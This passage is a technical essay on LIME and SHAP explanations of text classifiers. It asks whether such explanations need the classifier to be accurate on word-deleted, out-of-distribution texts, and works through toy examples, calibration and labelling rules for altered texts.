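# Whether a text classifier stays accurate on the altered texts used to explain it

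## How altered texts are used to explain a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate email, or positive and negative film reviews. For each text, it gives every category a number between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that the text belongs there, and it predicts the category with the highest number. Developers train a classifier by collecting texts that people have already labelled and adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions mostly match the labels.

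Many text classifiers start from BERT, a Google language model that developers train further on their own labelled texts. The larger version of BERT has roughly 340 million parameters, and no one can find the reason for a particular prediction by inspecting them. Researchers therefore treat such a classifier as a black box and try to explain its predictions by querying it. They commonly delete words from a text and observe how the output changes. The altered texts are often not sentences a person would write, and it is unclear how reliable the classifier's predictions on them are.

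Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on held-out texts, which are labelled texts set aside before training. The accuracy is the share of the classifier's predictions that match the labels. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words that drove its prediction on one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism category. The held-out posts came from the same newsgroups and presumably shared this pattern, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

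The crudest way to find the words behind a prediction, called leave-one-out, is to delete one word at a time and record how far the output falls. It needs only one query per word, plus one for the whole text, but *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that it misses redundancy. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", the classifier may stay confident when only one is deleted, and leave-one-out will then score both as unimportant. To catch such cases, a method has to delete several words at once, in many combinations.

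### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro and colleagues had developed a method of this sort, which they named LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any classifier, since all it needs is the outputs. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does with a text:

1. It splits the text into units, normally the distinct words. Call their number d.
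2. It makes altered texts. For each one it picks a number s at random between 1 and d, picks s of the distinct words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. The default is 5,000 altered texts. (Some versions put a placeholder such as "UNK" where the word stood, as Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, note.)
3. It runs the classifier on each altered text and records the output for the category in question.
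4. It gives each altered text a weight according to how much of the original remains. If a fraction t of the distinct words has gone, the weight is exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²), where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default.
5. It fits a linear regression g = b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, in which zⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared differences between g and the classifier's outputs, plus a penalty on large coefficients that hardly matters with so many samples.
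6. It shows the user the largest coefficients. A large positive wⱼ marks word j as evidence for the category, and a negative one marks it as evidence against.

The altered texts made from one original form its neighbourhood. The regression is the surrogate, a model simple enough to interpret that approximates the classifier near that original.

With these settings, s is equally likely to take any value from 1 to d, so the average altered text has lost slightly more than half of its distinct words. The weights partly compensate for this. A text that has lost half of its words gets about half the weight of an almost complete one, and a text that has lost nine tenths gets about 2% of that weight. But in the neighbourhood of a long text, the versions that have lost more than half of their words still hold a little under a fifth of the total weight.

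Mardaoui and Garreau also worked out what the coefficients converge to as the number of altered texts grows. The limit depends only on the classifier, the text and the settings. For a large bandwidth, where all weights are close to 1, it takes a simple form: up to a constant and small error terms, the coefficient of word j is

(average output on altered texts that keep word j) − (typical average output on altered texts that keep some other word).

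Both averages are over altered texts, so the importance that LIME assigns to a word summarizes how the classifier behaves on those texts. The classifier's output on the original text has almost no effect on that importance.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a method related to LIME that scores each word by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the change in output when the word is added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. Kernel SHAP, the version for black boxes, fits the same kind of regression as LIME, but with weights that make the coefficients add up exactly to the difference between the output for the whole text and a baseline output, such as the output for the text with every word removed.

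Both methods are old for the field but still widely used. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that cited the LIME paper by January 2025. Citations are weak evidence of use, and interviews are perhaps better. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists from industry and universities between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight used SHAP or a variant of it, seven used LIME, and all 15 used some method that alters the input. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. The sample is small, but surveys of the literature also report wide use. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, describe LIME as commonly used and SHAP as widely used in their review of methods for BERT-type models. For models that generate text, they mostly discuss other techniques, such as prompting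 the model to write out its reasoning. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still call methods that score individual inputs central to explainable AI, and they list alterations that fall outside the range of realistic data among the known ways such methods fail.

### A worked example

LIME's calculation can be done by hand for a four-word text such as "The food was nice," an example used in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020). Suppose that a classifier of restaurant reviews outputs 1 for "positive" whenever the word "nice" is present, and 0.5, which favors neither class, whenever it is absent. Each of the four words can be kept or removed, so there are 2⁴ = 16 versions of the text, from the full sentence to an empty one. To simplify the arithmetic, this example uses every version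 once, with equal weight, instead of LIME's random sample.

Each word is then present in eight of the 16 versions, and it occurs equally often with and without each of the other words. Because of this balance, a word's regression coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it.

| Word | Average output when present | Average output when absent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
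| The | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| food | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| was | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| nice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the eight versions that contain "food", four also contain "nice" and get 1, while the other four get 0.5, for an average of 0.75. The eight versions without "food" split the same way and also average 0.75. So the surrogate is 0.5, plus another 0.5 if "nice" is present, and it matches the classifier's output exactly on all 16 versions.

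The equal weights did no harm here because the fit was already perfect, so no reweighting could improve it. Mardaoui and Garreau prove a general result of this kind for LIME's own weights. If a model only detects whether one word is present, then as the number of samples grows, that word's coefficient approaches one and every other word's approaches zero. SHAP also attributes the whole change in output to "nice", because adding "nice" raises the output from 0.5 to 1 and adding any of the other three words leaves it unchanged, regardless of the order in which the words are added.

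The example works so well because the classifier applies the same rule to every text. It treats "food nice" just as it treats the full sentence, so a rule worked out from fragments also holds for whole sentences. A real classifier may not do this, and then the explanation can depend on which altered texts get the most weight. For a four-word text, Kernel SHAP gives equal weight to a version with one word left and a version with one word missing, while LIME's default formula gives the nearly complete version more than six times as much weight as the one-word version. LIME's result can also depend on its bandwidth setting. Mardaoui and Garreau show a text in which the word "came" has a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

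### Testing an explanation by deleting words again

Nobody knows a real classifier's rule in advance, so there is no known answer to check an explanation against. An explanation can be compared with the words people mark as justifying the label, but DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER* that agreement with human markings does not establish that the classifier relied on those words. A correct explanation can also score low. If a classifier relies on "Posting", the explanation should pick that word, but people would not mark it as justifying the label.

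Their benchmark, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, therefore includes two scores that involve the classifier itself. Write m(x) for the classifier's output on a text x, always for the category it predicted on the original, and r for the words that the explanation picks out as important. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x with r deleted)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

If an explanation has found the words that matter, removing them should lower the output a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those words should change the output little, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name. In the restaurant example, an explanation that picks "nice" has a comprehensiveness of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a sufficiency of 1 − 1 = 0. One that picks "food" has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.5, which is worse on both measures. LIME ranks words by importance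 rather than selecting a fixed set, so DeYoung and colleagues compute each score for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

On these scores LIME does rather well. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for a random ranking of the words, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. A stranger result came from a task of answering yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. LIME's sufficiency there was −0.154, which means that the classifier was on average more confident with only the selected fragments than with the full passage. This score is compatible with at least two explanations. The rest of the passage may have contained evidence for the opposite answer, or the classifier, which was poor at this task to begin with, may react to fragments in some way that has little to do with evidence.

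Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) stress in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that researchers commonly remove parts of the input both to create explanations and to evaluate them. A good evaluation score shows that the explanation predicts what the classifier does when words are removed. But if the classifier behaves differently on broken text than on whole text, the explanation and the score can both be wrong, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

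### Whole texts and broken texts

Researchers usually describe this worry in terms of distributions. A distribution is a source of texts together with the probability that it yields each possible text. A text is in-distribution for a classifier if it comes from the same source as the training texts, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. For a classifier trained on reviews from a restaurant website, other reviews from that website are in-distribution and hospital records are out-of-distribution. Held-out texts are in-distribution because developers take them from the same collection as the training texts. Held-out accuracy therefore estimates in-distribution accuracy, the share of correct predictions on new texts from the same source. It does not directly measure accuracy on texts from other sources.

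Deleting random words from reviews produces a different distribution of texts, including fragments such as "food was" that few visitors to the website write. Rychener and colleagues argue that an explanation built on altered texts can be truthful only if the classifier stays accurate on those texts. In their view, nothing guarantees this accuracy unless the texts remain in-distribution, and texts with single words deleted do not. Developers tested the classifier on whole texts, but the explanation relies on its outputs for thousands of altered ones, so high accuracy on whole reviews may not be a reason to trust its output for "food was".

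## Whether a truthful explanation needs an accurate classifier

Written out step by step, the argument of Rychener and colleagues goes like this:

1. LIME and SHAP fit an explanation to the classifier's outputs on altered texts.
2. Such an explanation is truthful only if the classifier is as accurate on the altered texts as on whole ones.
3. Nothing guarantees that accuracy unless the altered texts are in-distribution.
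4. Deleting single words produces out-of-distribution texts.
5. So nothing guarantees that an explanation built by deleting words is truthful.

The argument concludes only that there is no guarantee these explanations are truthful, and many of them still could be. Most of its steps concern how the methods work or how texts are distributed, which theorems and measurements can help assess. But the premise that a truthful explanation requires an accurate classifier concerns what makes an explanation true, and Rychener and colleagues support it only with a short example. If that premise is wrong, the conclusion does not follow, even if all the other steps are right.

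### A classifier that needs a verb

For example, an imaginary classifier might identify the sentiment of every natural text correctly but predict the opposite sentiment for any text without a verb. If the verb is deleted from "The food was nice", the classifier makes a mistake. Rychener and colleagues write that an explanation built on such texts "does not reflect the behaviour of the classifier on natural (ID) text", where ID stands for in-distribution.

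They do not work out the explanation, but it is easy to do from the 16 versions of this sentence. Suppose the output for "positive" is 1 when both "was" and "nice" are present, 0 when "nice" is present without "was", and 0.5 whenever "nice" is missing, since nothing is left to judge. As before, each version counts once, with equal weight.

| Word | Average output when present | Average output when absent | Coefficient |
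|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| was | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| nice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Of the eight versions that contain "nice", four also contain "was" and get 1, and the other four get 0. Their average is 0.5, the same as for the versions without "nice", so the explanation gives all the credit to "was" and none to "nice". But the classifier is perfect on natural text, so changing "nice" to "awful" in the full sentence changes the output from 1 to 0. Someone who trusted the explanation would expect no change.

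The exact zero comes from the equal weights. With LIME's own sampling and default weights, which are larger for nearly complete texts, the coefficients are about 0.64 for "was" and 0.14 for "nice", so the coefficient for "was" is still more than four times as large. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0, as in the table. Testing the explanation by deleting words again would not reveal a problem either. Deleting "was" lowers the output by 1 and deleting "nice" lowers it by 0.5, so an explanation that picks "was" scores better on comprehensiveness. It also scores better on sufficiency.

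A defender of LIME can reply that the explanation is correct because the classifier does depend on the verb. A developer who did not know this has learned something important, particularly if some customers write "Food nice" when they are in a hurry. On this view, the wrong predictions are part of the behaviour the explanation is supposed to describe.

This seems right about "was", but the zero for "nice" is misleading even as a description of the function. Adding "nice" raises the output by 0.5 when the verb is present and lowers it by 0.5 when the verb is absent, and the zero is the average of the two. A regression with one coefficient per word cannot express that. It misses the true output by 0.25 on every one of the 16 versions, so a look at the quality of the fit would at least have given a warning. Adding a product term solves the problem:

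output = 0.5 − 0.5 × nice + nice × was,

where each word stands for 1 or 0, as in LIME's regression. This formula matches all 16 outputs. For sentences with a verb it reduces to 0.5 + 0.5 × nice, which is what someone interested in natural text wanted to know.

So one can build a truthful explanation of this classifier from altered texts that it often misclassifies. The surrogate's simple form harmed the explanation at least as much as the classifier's mistakes did. This finding matters more in principle than as a practical remedy, because a review with 100 distinct words has 4,950 pairs of words and far more combinations of three or four.

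### All inputs or natural text

Rychener and colleagues disagree with the defender of LIME partly about what an explanation should be truthful about. If it should be truthful about the classifier's behaviour on every input, including fragments, then the accuracy premise is wrong, because whatever the classifier outputs for a fragment is its behaviour on that fragment. Rychener and colleagues instead have in mind the classifier's behaviour on natural text. Outputs on fragments are only indirect evidence of that behaviour, and it is reasonable to ask what makes them good evidence.

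Researchers have had much the same dispute about Shapley values. Calculating them requires a model's outputs when only some features of the input are known. A feature is a single item of the input, such as a word or an applicant's income. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to fill in the unknown features. The interventional version uses values from the data regardless of the known features, so it can create combinations that never occur. The observational version uses only values that occur together with the known ones. If f is the model and S is the set of known features, the interventional version takes the average E[f(x) | do(S)], where "do" means that someone has set those features by hand, and the observational version takes E[f(x) | S].

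Deleting words is closer to the interventional version, because it also ignores which words belong together. The observational version would treat the verb sentence very differently. It would complete "The food … nice" with words that natural reviews have in that position, such as "was", "is" or "tasted". All of these are verbs, so the output would be 1. If the natural completions of a text without "nice" are half positive and half negative, the average output there is 0.5. The coefficients then become 0.5 for "nice" and 0 for "was", the reverse of the result from deletion, although the classifier is the same. (This ignores completions such as "was not".)

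Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the application. Their first case is a bank whose rejected loan applicants want to know what they could change. The bank's model makes the decision, so the explanation should be about that model. To test this, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and simulated applicants who set their highest-ranked features to the average value, one at a time, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell far more when applicants followed the ranking from interventional values than when they followed the ranking from observational ones.

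In their other case, from biology, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes plus noise, and trained a linear model that ignores most genes. This time the observational values were better, placing more of the 40 genes near the top of the ranking. When several genes are correlated, such a model tends to use only one of them, and a biologist does not much care which one.

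The observational version, however, can give importance to a feature the model does not use. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not among the inputs, yet the observational values gave it some importance because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues conclude that staying true to the model is best for most uses of explanations, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

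*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends the observational version for models with highly correlated inputs, a group that presumably includes text classifiers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between versions as a source of controversy.

The leukaemia case may also show why the accuracy premise looks plausible. Anyone who uses a model to learn about the world needs the model to be right. If the model of drug response had done no better than chance, its explanation would have been worthless for finding genes. Similarly, a restaurant owner who explains a review classifier to learn what diners like needs an accurate classifier. But finding out what the classifier does, on any kind of text, is a different aim. Rychener and colleagues state their premise for explanations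 of the classifier, so it needs a separate defence.

### Correct explanations of inaccurate classifiers

A linear bag-of-words classifier is a counterexample to that premise. It ignores word order and adds up a fixed weight for each word that is present, so its score for a text is b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d. LIME's surrogate has the same form. If LIME works from these scores, its regression recovers every weight exactly, apart from the tiny effect of its penalty term.

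Suppose bad training labels gave "food" a weight of 0.3 and "nice" a weight of only 0.1, and the classifier gets 60% of whole reviews right. It will probably do even worse on fragments, which contain less evidence. LIME still returns 0.3 and 0.1. The classifier uses these weights for both whole reviews and fragments, so the explanation is truthful about both. It is also useful, because the developer needs to discover that "food" has too much weight. People often want an explanation because they suspect that a classifier is bad, so explanations would be less useful if only good classifiers could have truthful ones.

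The recovery is exact only in this simple setting. Many bag-of-words classifiers use TF-IDF, which gives a word a higher value if it is frequent in the text and rare in other texts. The usual version rescales the values in each text to a fixed total length, so deleting some words increases the values of the rest. For these linear classifiers, Mardaoui and Garreau find that a word's coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of the word's weight and its TF-IDF value. This result assumes a large bandwidth and has small errors that shrink as the text gets longer. The constant is the same for every word, so it does not change how the words rank. Converting the scores into probabilities adds further distortion because the conversion is not linear. None of these errors depends on how often the classifier is right.

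Shapley values are also computed without the correct labels. For a linear model, Chen and colleagues note that the interventional Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the model's weight for the feature, xᵢ is the feature's value in this input, and μᵢ is its average.

Rychener and colleagues accept removing words for bag-of-words classifiers, as long as these do not use sequences of adjacent words as features. This exception is hard to reconcile with their premise, because "Food was" is unnatural text whether the classifier is a bag of words or BERT, and neither is guaranteed to classify it accurately. The exception makes sense if the real requirement is that a word has the same effect in a fragment as in a whole text. Bag-of-words classifiers meet this requirement by construction, whether or not they are accurate.

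### Wrong explanations of accurate classifiers

Accuracy on the altered texts is not enough for a truthful explanation either. Suppose a classifier judges the review "Food was nice. Four stars." by its adjective when the review is complete, but by its star rating when any word is missing. Both are sensible cues. The classifier outputs 0.95 for the whole review and for every altered version that contains "four", and 0.6 for every other version, so it predicts "positive" for all 32 versions. If each version keeps the label of the original, which is a debatable assumption, all of these predictions are correct.

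LIME's regression gives "four" a coefficient of 0.35 and every other word zero, and it fits all 32 outputs exactly. But on complete reviews the classifier ignores the rating. Changing "Four" to "One" does not change the output, while changing "nice" to "awful" reverses the prediction. The explanation is therefore wrong about natural text, and neither the accuracy nor the fit would reveal the error. Real classifiers are unlikely to switch so sharply between cues, but a gradual shift from one cue to another as words are removed seems quite possible and would cause a milder form of the same error.

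Another weakness of accuracy is that it depends only on which category gets the highest output, while LIME and SHAP use the outputs themselves. Temperature scaling, for example, can change the outputs a lot without changing accuracy. It divides the classifier's raw scores by a positive number T before converting them into probabilities. A large T makes the probabilities less extreme, but the order of the categories never changes. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, choose a different T depending on how much of the input the explanation method has altered.

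Suppose someone rescales a text classifier this way and keeps T = 1 for whole texts. The rescaled classifier behaves identically to the original on all natural text, and it makes the same predictions on altered text, so its accuracy there is also the same. Yet LIME will generally give the two classifiers different coefficients. The two sets of coefficients cannot both be correct about natural text, because the classifiers do not differ there. So accuracy on altered text cannot be what makes an explanation truthful.

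An explanation can mislead even if the model never makes a wrong prediction. Hase and colleagues take an example from earlier work, in which a model decides whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. If the sequence is cut down to a single 8, the model still answers correctly that there are more 8s. A search for the smallest part that preserves the answer will therefore return one 8, although there is evidence that the model counts all the 8s and 1s. Hase and colleagues reply to critics of such searches that the search found what it was designed to find. Anyone who wants to know which digits the model "uses" has to define "uses" first and then search for digits that fit the definition. This is fair, but it also means that the explanation may not be the one the reader wanted, even when the model is accurate and the search succeeds.

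### Calibration and consistency

Decker and colleagues defend a more refined version of the accuracy premise, which requires calibration instead of accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if its outputs match how often it is right. For example, of the texts it scores 0.8 for "positive", 80% should be positive. They argue that reliable explanations require calibration on the altered inputs, and that calibration on unaltered ones is not enough.

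Their main result on explanations of single predictions is a bound. Let φ be the explanation of a classifier and φ* the one it would have if it were perfectly calibrated on all altered inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) ‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2 × CE + √(8 log(1/δ)),

where d is the number of features and CE is the largest calibration error over all choices of which features to alter. The left-hand side is the average squared difference between the two explanations.

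The bound is very weak. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), its last term is about 4.9 even if the calibration error is zero, yet the squared difference can never exceed 4, because Shapley values for an output between 0 and 1 lie between −1 and 1. The bound also compares φ with φ*, which explains a recalibrated classifier whose outputs on altered inputs differ from those of the real one. If the aim is to describe the real classifier on all inputs, φ is already correct, and moving it towards φ* makes it worse.

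The case for requiring calibration is stronger when the explanation is about the classifier's performance. Decker and colleagues define the predictive power of a set of features as the amount by which knowing them reduces the classifier's loss. Loss measures error against the true labels, so correctness matters to this kind of explanation. They prove that predictive power equals the information the outputs carry about the label, minus the calibration error, plus a term for the baseline at which all features are altered.

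Their experiments are consistent with this. On a dataset about electricity, removing the three features ranked highest after recalibration and then training a new model raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% when the ranking came from the original outputs. This suggests that recalibration helps find features that are informative about the label. It is less clear whether recalibration helps find the features the original classifier relied on, because the test trains new models. The experiments also used only tables and images, not text.

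For behaviour on natural text, *Explaining by Removing* contains a more suitable condition. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats an output on partial input as an estimate made with some of the information missing, and asks when such estimates obey the laws of probability together with the classifier's outputs on complete inputs. For a given distribution of inputs there is exactly one way to satisfy this:

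F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Consistency requires the classifier's output for the remaining words x_S to equal its average output over all complete texts that contain them, weighted by how likely those texts are. It does not require any of the outputs to be correct, so a classifier that is wrong about most reviews can satisfy it. If consistency holds for natural text, every output used in the explanation is an average of the classifier's outputs on natural text.

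The verb classifier violates this condition because its output for "The food nice" is 0, while its average over the natural completions is 1. Deletion is consistent only with an artificial distribution in which the deleted words are always absent. *Explaining by Removing* partly justifies replacing features with default values, as LIME does. This replacement approximates the natural average if the features are independent and the model is linear, but both assumptions rarely hold in practice, and words in a sentence are not independent.

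Consistency is sufficient but probably too strict. The bag-of-words classifier usually violates it, because its score for "food" alone lacks the contributions of the other words in a complete review, yet deleting words still recovers its weights. A weaker requirement, that a word should have the same effect in fragments as in whole texts, fits both cases better. Much of Rychener and colleagues' argument still holds if this requirement replaces accuracy, because high accuracy on whole reviews is no evidence that "nice" has the same effect on BERT's output once the verb is deleted.

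### What people expect an explanation to tell them

Hase and colleagues also think that explanations should not rely on out-of-distribution inputs, but they reject a common argument for this view. Earlier researchers had argued that when a model does worse on an altered input, one cannot tell whether the loss of information or the change of distribution is responsible. Hase and colleagues answer that for a single trained model "there is no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence", because the output changed when the words were replaced. The model might have reacted differently if such inputs had been in-distribution, but it would then have been a different model, trained on different data.

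This supports the defender of LIME in the dispute over the verb. It leaves open what the drop says about natural text, but it does show that being out-of-distribution does not make an explanation false as an account of one model. Hase and colleagues conclude that the case against such inputs needs a stronger argument, and they offer one based on what people take explanations to mean. An explanation is "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, if people expect it to convey one kind of information and it conveys another. The argument runs roughly as follows:

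1. People expect an explanation to reflect how the model has learned to treat words as evidence.
2. Training provides no examples of out-of-distribution inputs, so the outputs on them depend heavily on other things. These include the random seed, which fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the training texts, and the model's prior, meaning the tendencies it has before it learns the task.
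3. An explanation built on such outputs therefore partly reflects the seed and the prior, which people do not expect.

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with BERT's "MASK" placeholder. Since each input is only one word, every altered input is the same placeholder, and a word's importance is the model's output for that word minus its output for the placeholder. The placeholder never occurs in the dictionary, so the model cannot have learned what to output for it from the training data.

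Suppose the output for "nice" is 0.9. If one seed leads to an output of 0.5 for the placeholder, the importance of "nice" is 0.4. If another seed leads to 0.95, the importance is −0.05, and "nice" appears to count slightly against a positive prediction, even though the model has learned the same thing about "nice" in both cases. Comparisons between words are unaffected, because the same arbitrary output is subtracted from each. If the output for "superb" is 0.98, its importance is 0.08 higher than that of "nice" with either seed. The problem is likely to be worse in longer texts, where each fragment can have its own arbitrary output and these need not cancel.

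The example is also slightly oversimplified, because Google originally trained BERT to guess words hidden behind the same placeholder. Hase and colleagues count an input as out-of-distribution if it does not come from the data used in the final training stage, so anything BERT learned earlier belongs to the prior. But it is not obvious that people would object to an explanation that reflects what BERT learned about language before it was trained on reviews, and they might object more to one that reflects a random number.

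The argument's strength depends first on whether people have the expectations it attributes to them. Hase and colleagues suggest these expectations without surveying anyone. They have in mind a typical person who has heard that explanations identify the words "important" to a decision, and acknowledge that different groups may interpret explanations differently. The rejected loan applicant is a difficult case for them. If a chance effect of the random seed contributed to the bank's refusal, the applicant would want the explanation to include it, and removing its influence would make the explanation less truthful about the model that made the decision.

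The seed also matters on ordinary text, as Hase and colleagues admit. If people want explanations free of its influence, then explanations that use only natural text fail too. The argument has to be that the influence is much larger on altered text. This is plausible, because training limits how far two models can differ on whole reviews and does so less directly on fragments. But even without fragments in the training data, training partly constrains the outputs on them, because the same parameters process both kinds of text. In a bag-of-words classifier, the weights learned from whole reviews determine the output for every fragment. BERT is presumably somewhere between the bag-of-words classifier and the placeholder example.

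Despite these doubts, the argument improves on the accuracy premise in one important way, because it does not require the classifier to be right. A model that has learned a bad rule from its data, such as treating "Posting" as a sign of atheism, can have an explanation that is exactly what people expect. Hase and colleagues say explicitly that a good explanation reflects what the model has learned, even if that is bad. They measure accuracy on altered inputs, but only as a rough indicator of how far those inputs are from the training distribution.

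The argument also leads to a test that doesn't require labels for the altered texts. One can train the same classifier several times with different seeds and compare the outputs. If the classifiers agree on whole reviews but their outputs for "food was" vary widely, an explanation that relies on such fragments depends heavily on chance. If they agree on the fragments too, the complaint about the seed is much weaker, although the classifiers could still all respond oddly to missing verbs because of their common prior.

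## What the correct label of an altered text is

Measuring accuracy requires a label for every text. People have labelled the whole reviews, but nobody has labelled "The food was", which expresses no opinion. Rychener and colleagues remove the verb from "The food was nice" and call a negative prediction for the result incorrect. Few readers would disagree, since "The food nice" is still plainly positive. But they give no rule for labelling harder cases, and the meaning of their accuracy premise depends on that rule.

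The correct label of an altered text could be the label of the original, a new label that people give the altered text, or the probability of each label given only the words that remain. Two altered versions of the negative review "The food was not good" show how much these definitions differ.

| Rule | "The food was good" ("not" deleted) | "The food was" ("not" and "good" deleted) |
|---|---|---|
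| Inherited label | negative | negative |
| Fresh human label | positive | cannot tell |
| Probability given the remaining words | probably positive | uncertain |

### The inherited label

Inherited labels are popular because they require no new labeling. Hase and colleagues use them to measure how much accuracy falls when they remove 20%, 50% or 80% of a text. The rule is reasonable if the remaining words still make the same point as the original, but it assigns poor labels to both versions in the table. "The food was good" is an ordinary positive sentence, yet the rule treats a positive classification as a mistake. "The food was" counts as negative here but as positive when it comes from "The food was nice", so a classifier given only those three words cannot label both correctly.

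This is a problem for the claim that a classifier is guaranteed to be accurate on altered texts if they stay in-distribution. "The food was good" is a natural review, but a classifier that is perfect on natural text will still be wrong about it when scored against the inherited label. Rychener and colleagues recommend deleting whole sentences, but this does not avoid the problem. If a review reads "The room was dirty. We loved every minute anyway," deleting the second sentence leaves a natural text that is negative, although its inherited label is positive.

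In their own experiment, the classifier has to decide whether a passage answers a given question, and a good explanation should pick the sentence that contains the answer. If that sentence is deleted and nothing else in the passage answers the question, the correct label changes from "answerable" to "not answerable". If the classifier still predicted "answerable", the explanation method would have no way to find the sentence.

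The same difficulty is clearest when a classifier returns only a label, 1 for "positive" or 0 for "negative", without a probability. Suppose that the classifier is perfectly accurate on the whole neighbourhood of "The food was nice". Every altered version inherits the label "positive", so the classifier must output 1 for all 16 versions, including the empty one. LIME's regression then fits a constant of 1, and every word's coefficient is zero. The Shapley values are also zero, because adding a word never changes the output.

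If accuracy is slightly below 100%, the coefficients are still small. When all versions count equally and the classifier gets a fraction a of them right, no coefficient can be larger in size than 2(1 − a), which is 0.1 at 95% accuracy. This is because a word's coefficient is the difference between the error rate on versions without the word and the error rate on versions with it. Each group is half of the neighbourhood, so neither error rate can exceed 2(1 − a). For example, a classifier that errs only on the empty version of "The food was nice" gives all four words a coefficient of 0.125, entirely because of that one error.

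Under the inherited label, a classifier that outputs "positive" whenever "nice" is present and "negative" otherwise is right on only half of the neighbourhood. Yet LIME gives "nice" a coefficient of 1 and the other words zero, which is exactly the classifier's rule. So for classifiers that return only labels, the inherited label reverses the accuracy premise, because all the information in the explanation comes from predictions that count as mistakes.

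The problem is less severe when the explanation uses probabilities. In the four-star review example, every prediction matched the inherited label, but the probability still varied and "four" got a positive coefficient. LIME normally uses probabilities, so the argument about constant outputs does not show that its usual explanations are empty. But perfect accuracy on the inherited labels still means that deleting a word never reverses the prediction. Deleting "not" from "The food was not good" should reverse it, and an explanation of that sentence ought to show this.

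The premise also cannot hold perfectly for all reviews at once. LIME sometimes deletes every word, so the empty text belongs to every review's neighbourhood and would have to be positive in some and negative in others. Theorems that extend accuracy from one distribution to another usually assume that each input has the same correct label in both, and inherited labels break this assumption.

### Fresh human labels

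Asking people to label the altered text solves the problem with "not", since they will call "The food was good" positive. For "The food was", they need the option to say that they cannot tell. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) uses a similar design for questions about altered passages. Two annotators each select the shortest part of the passage that answers the question, or leave the answer blank if they are confident there is none. A third annotator settles any disagreement.

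A sentiment classifier with two categories must label every text, even those that people can't, so someone has to decide how to score it on those texts. Suppose people can label 60 of 100 altered texts and the classifier agrees with them on 54. Leaving out the other 40 texts gives an accuracy of 90%, while counting them all as mistakes gives 54%. The first method omits texts that the explanation uses, and the second penalizes the classifier for lacking a category. A third option is to count any output near 0.5 as correct for those 40 texts, but this requires choosing how near it must be.

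Human labels also depend on what annotators know about the alteration. An annotator who sees only "The food was good" will be sure it is positive, but one who knows that a word is missing before "good" may wonder whether the word was "not".

### The probability of each label

Let q be the probability that a natural review is positive, given only the remaining words and their positions. As a made-up example, if 60% of reviews that begin "The food was" are positive, then q for that fragment is 0.6. The best possible output is 0.6, and a classifier that outputs 0.99 is overconfident even if the original review was positive. For the empty text, q is the share of all reviews that are positive.

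The correct probability for an altered text depends on whether the text shows that a word is missing. If a placeholder marks the gap, "The food was … good" could have been "very good", "really good" or "not good", and q is an average over these possibilities. If the word is deleted without a placeholder, "The food was good" may be a complete review, for which q is close to 1.

Inherited labels turn out to be useful for checking such probabilities, although they are poor answers for individual texts. Let f be the classifier's output for a fragment, and let y be 1 if the original was positive and 0 if it was negative. Over many originals that yield the same fragment, the average squared error is

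E[(f − y)²] = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

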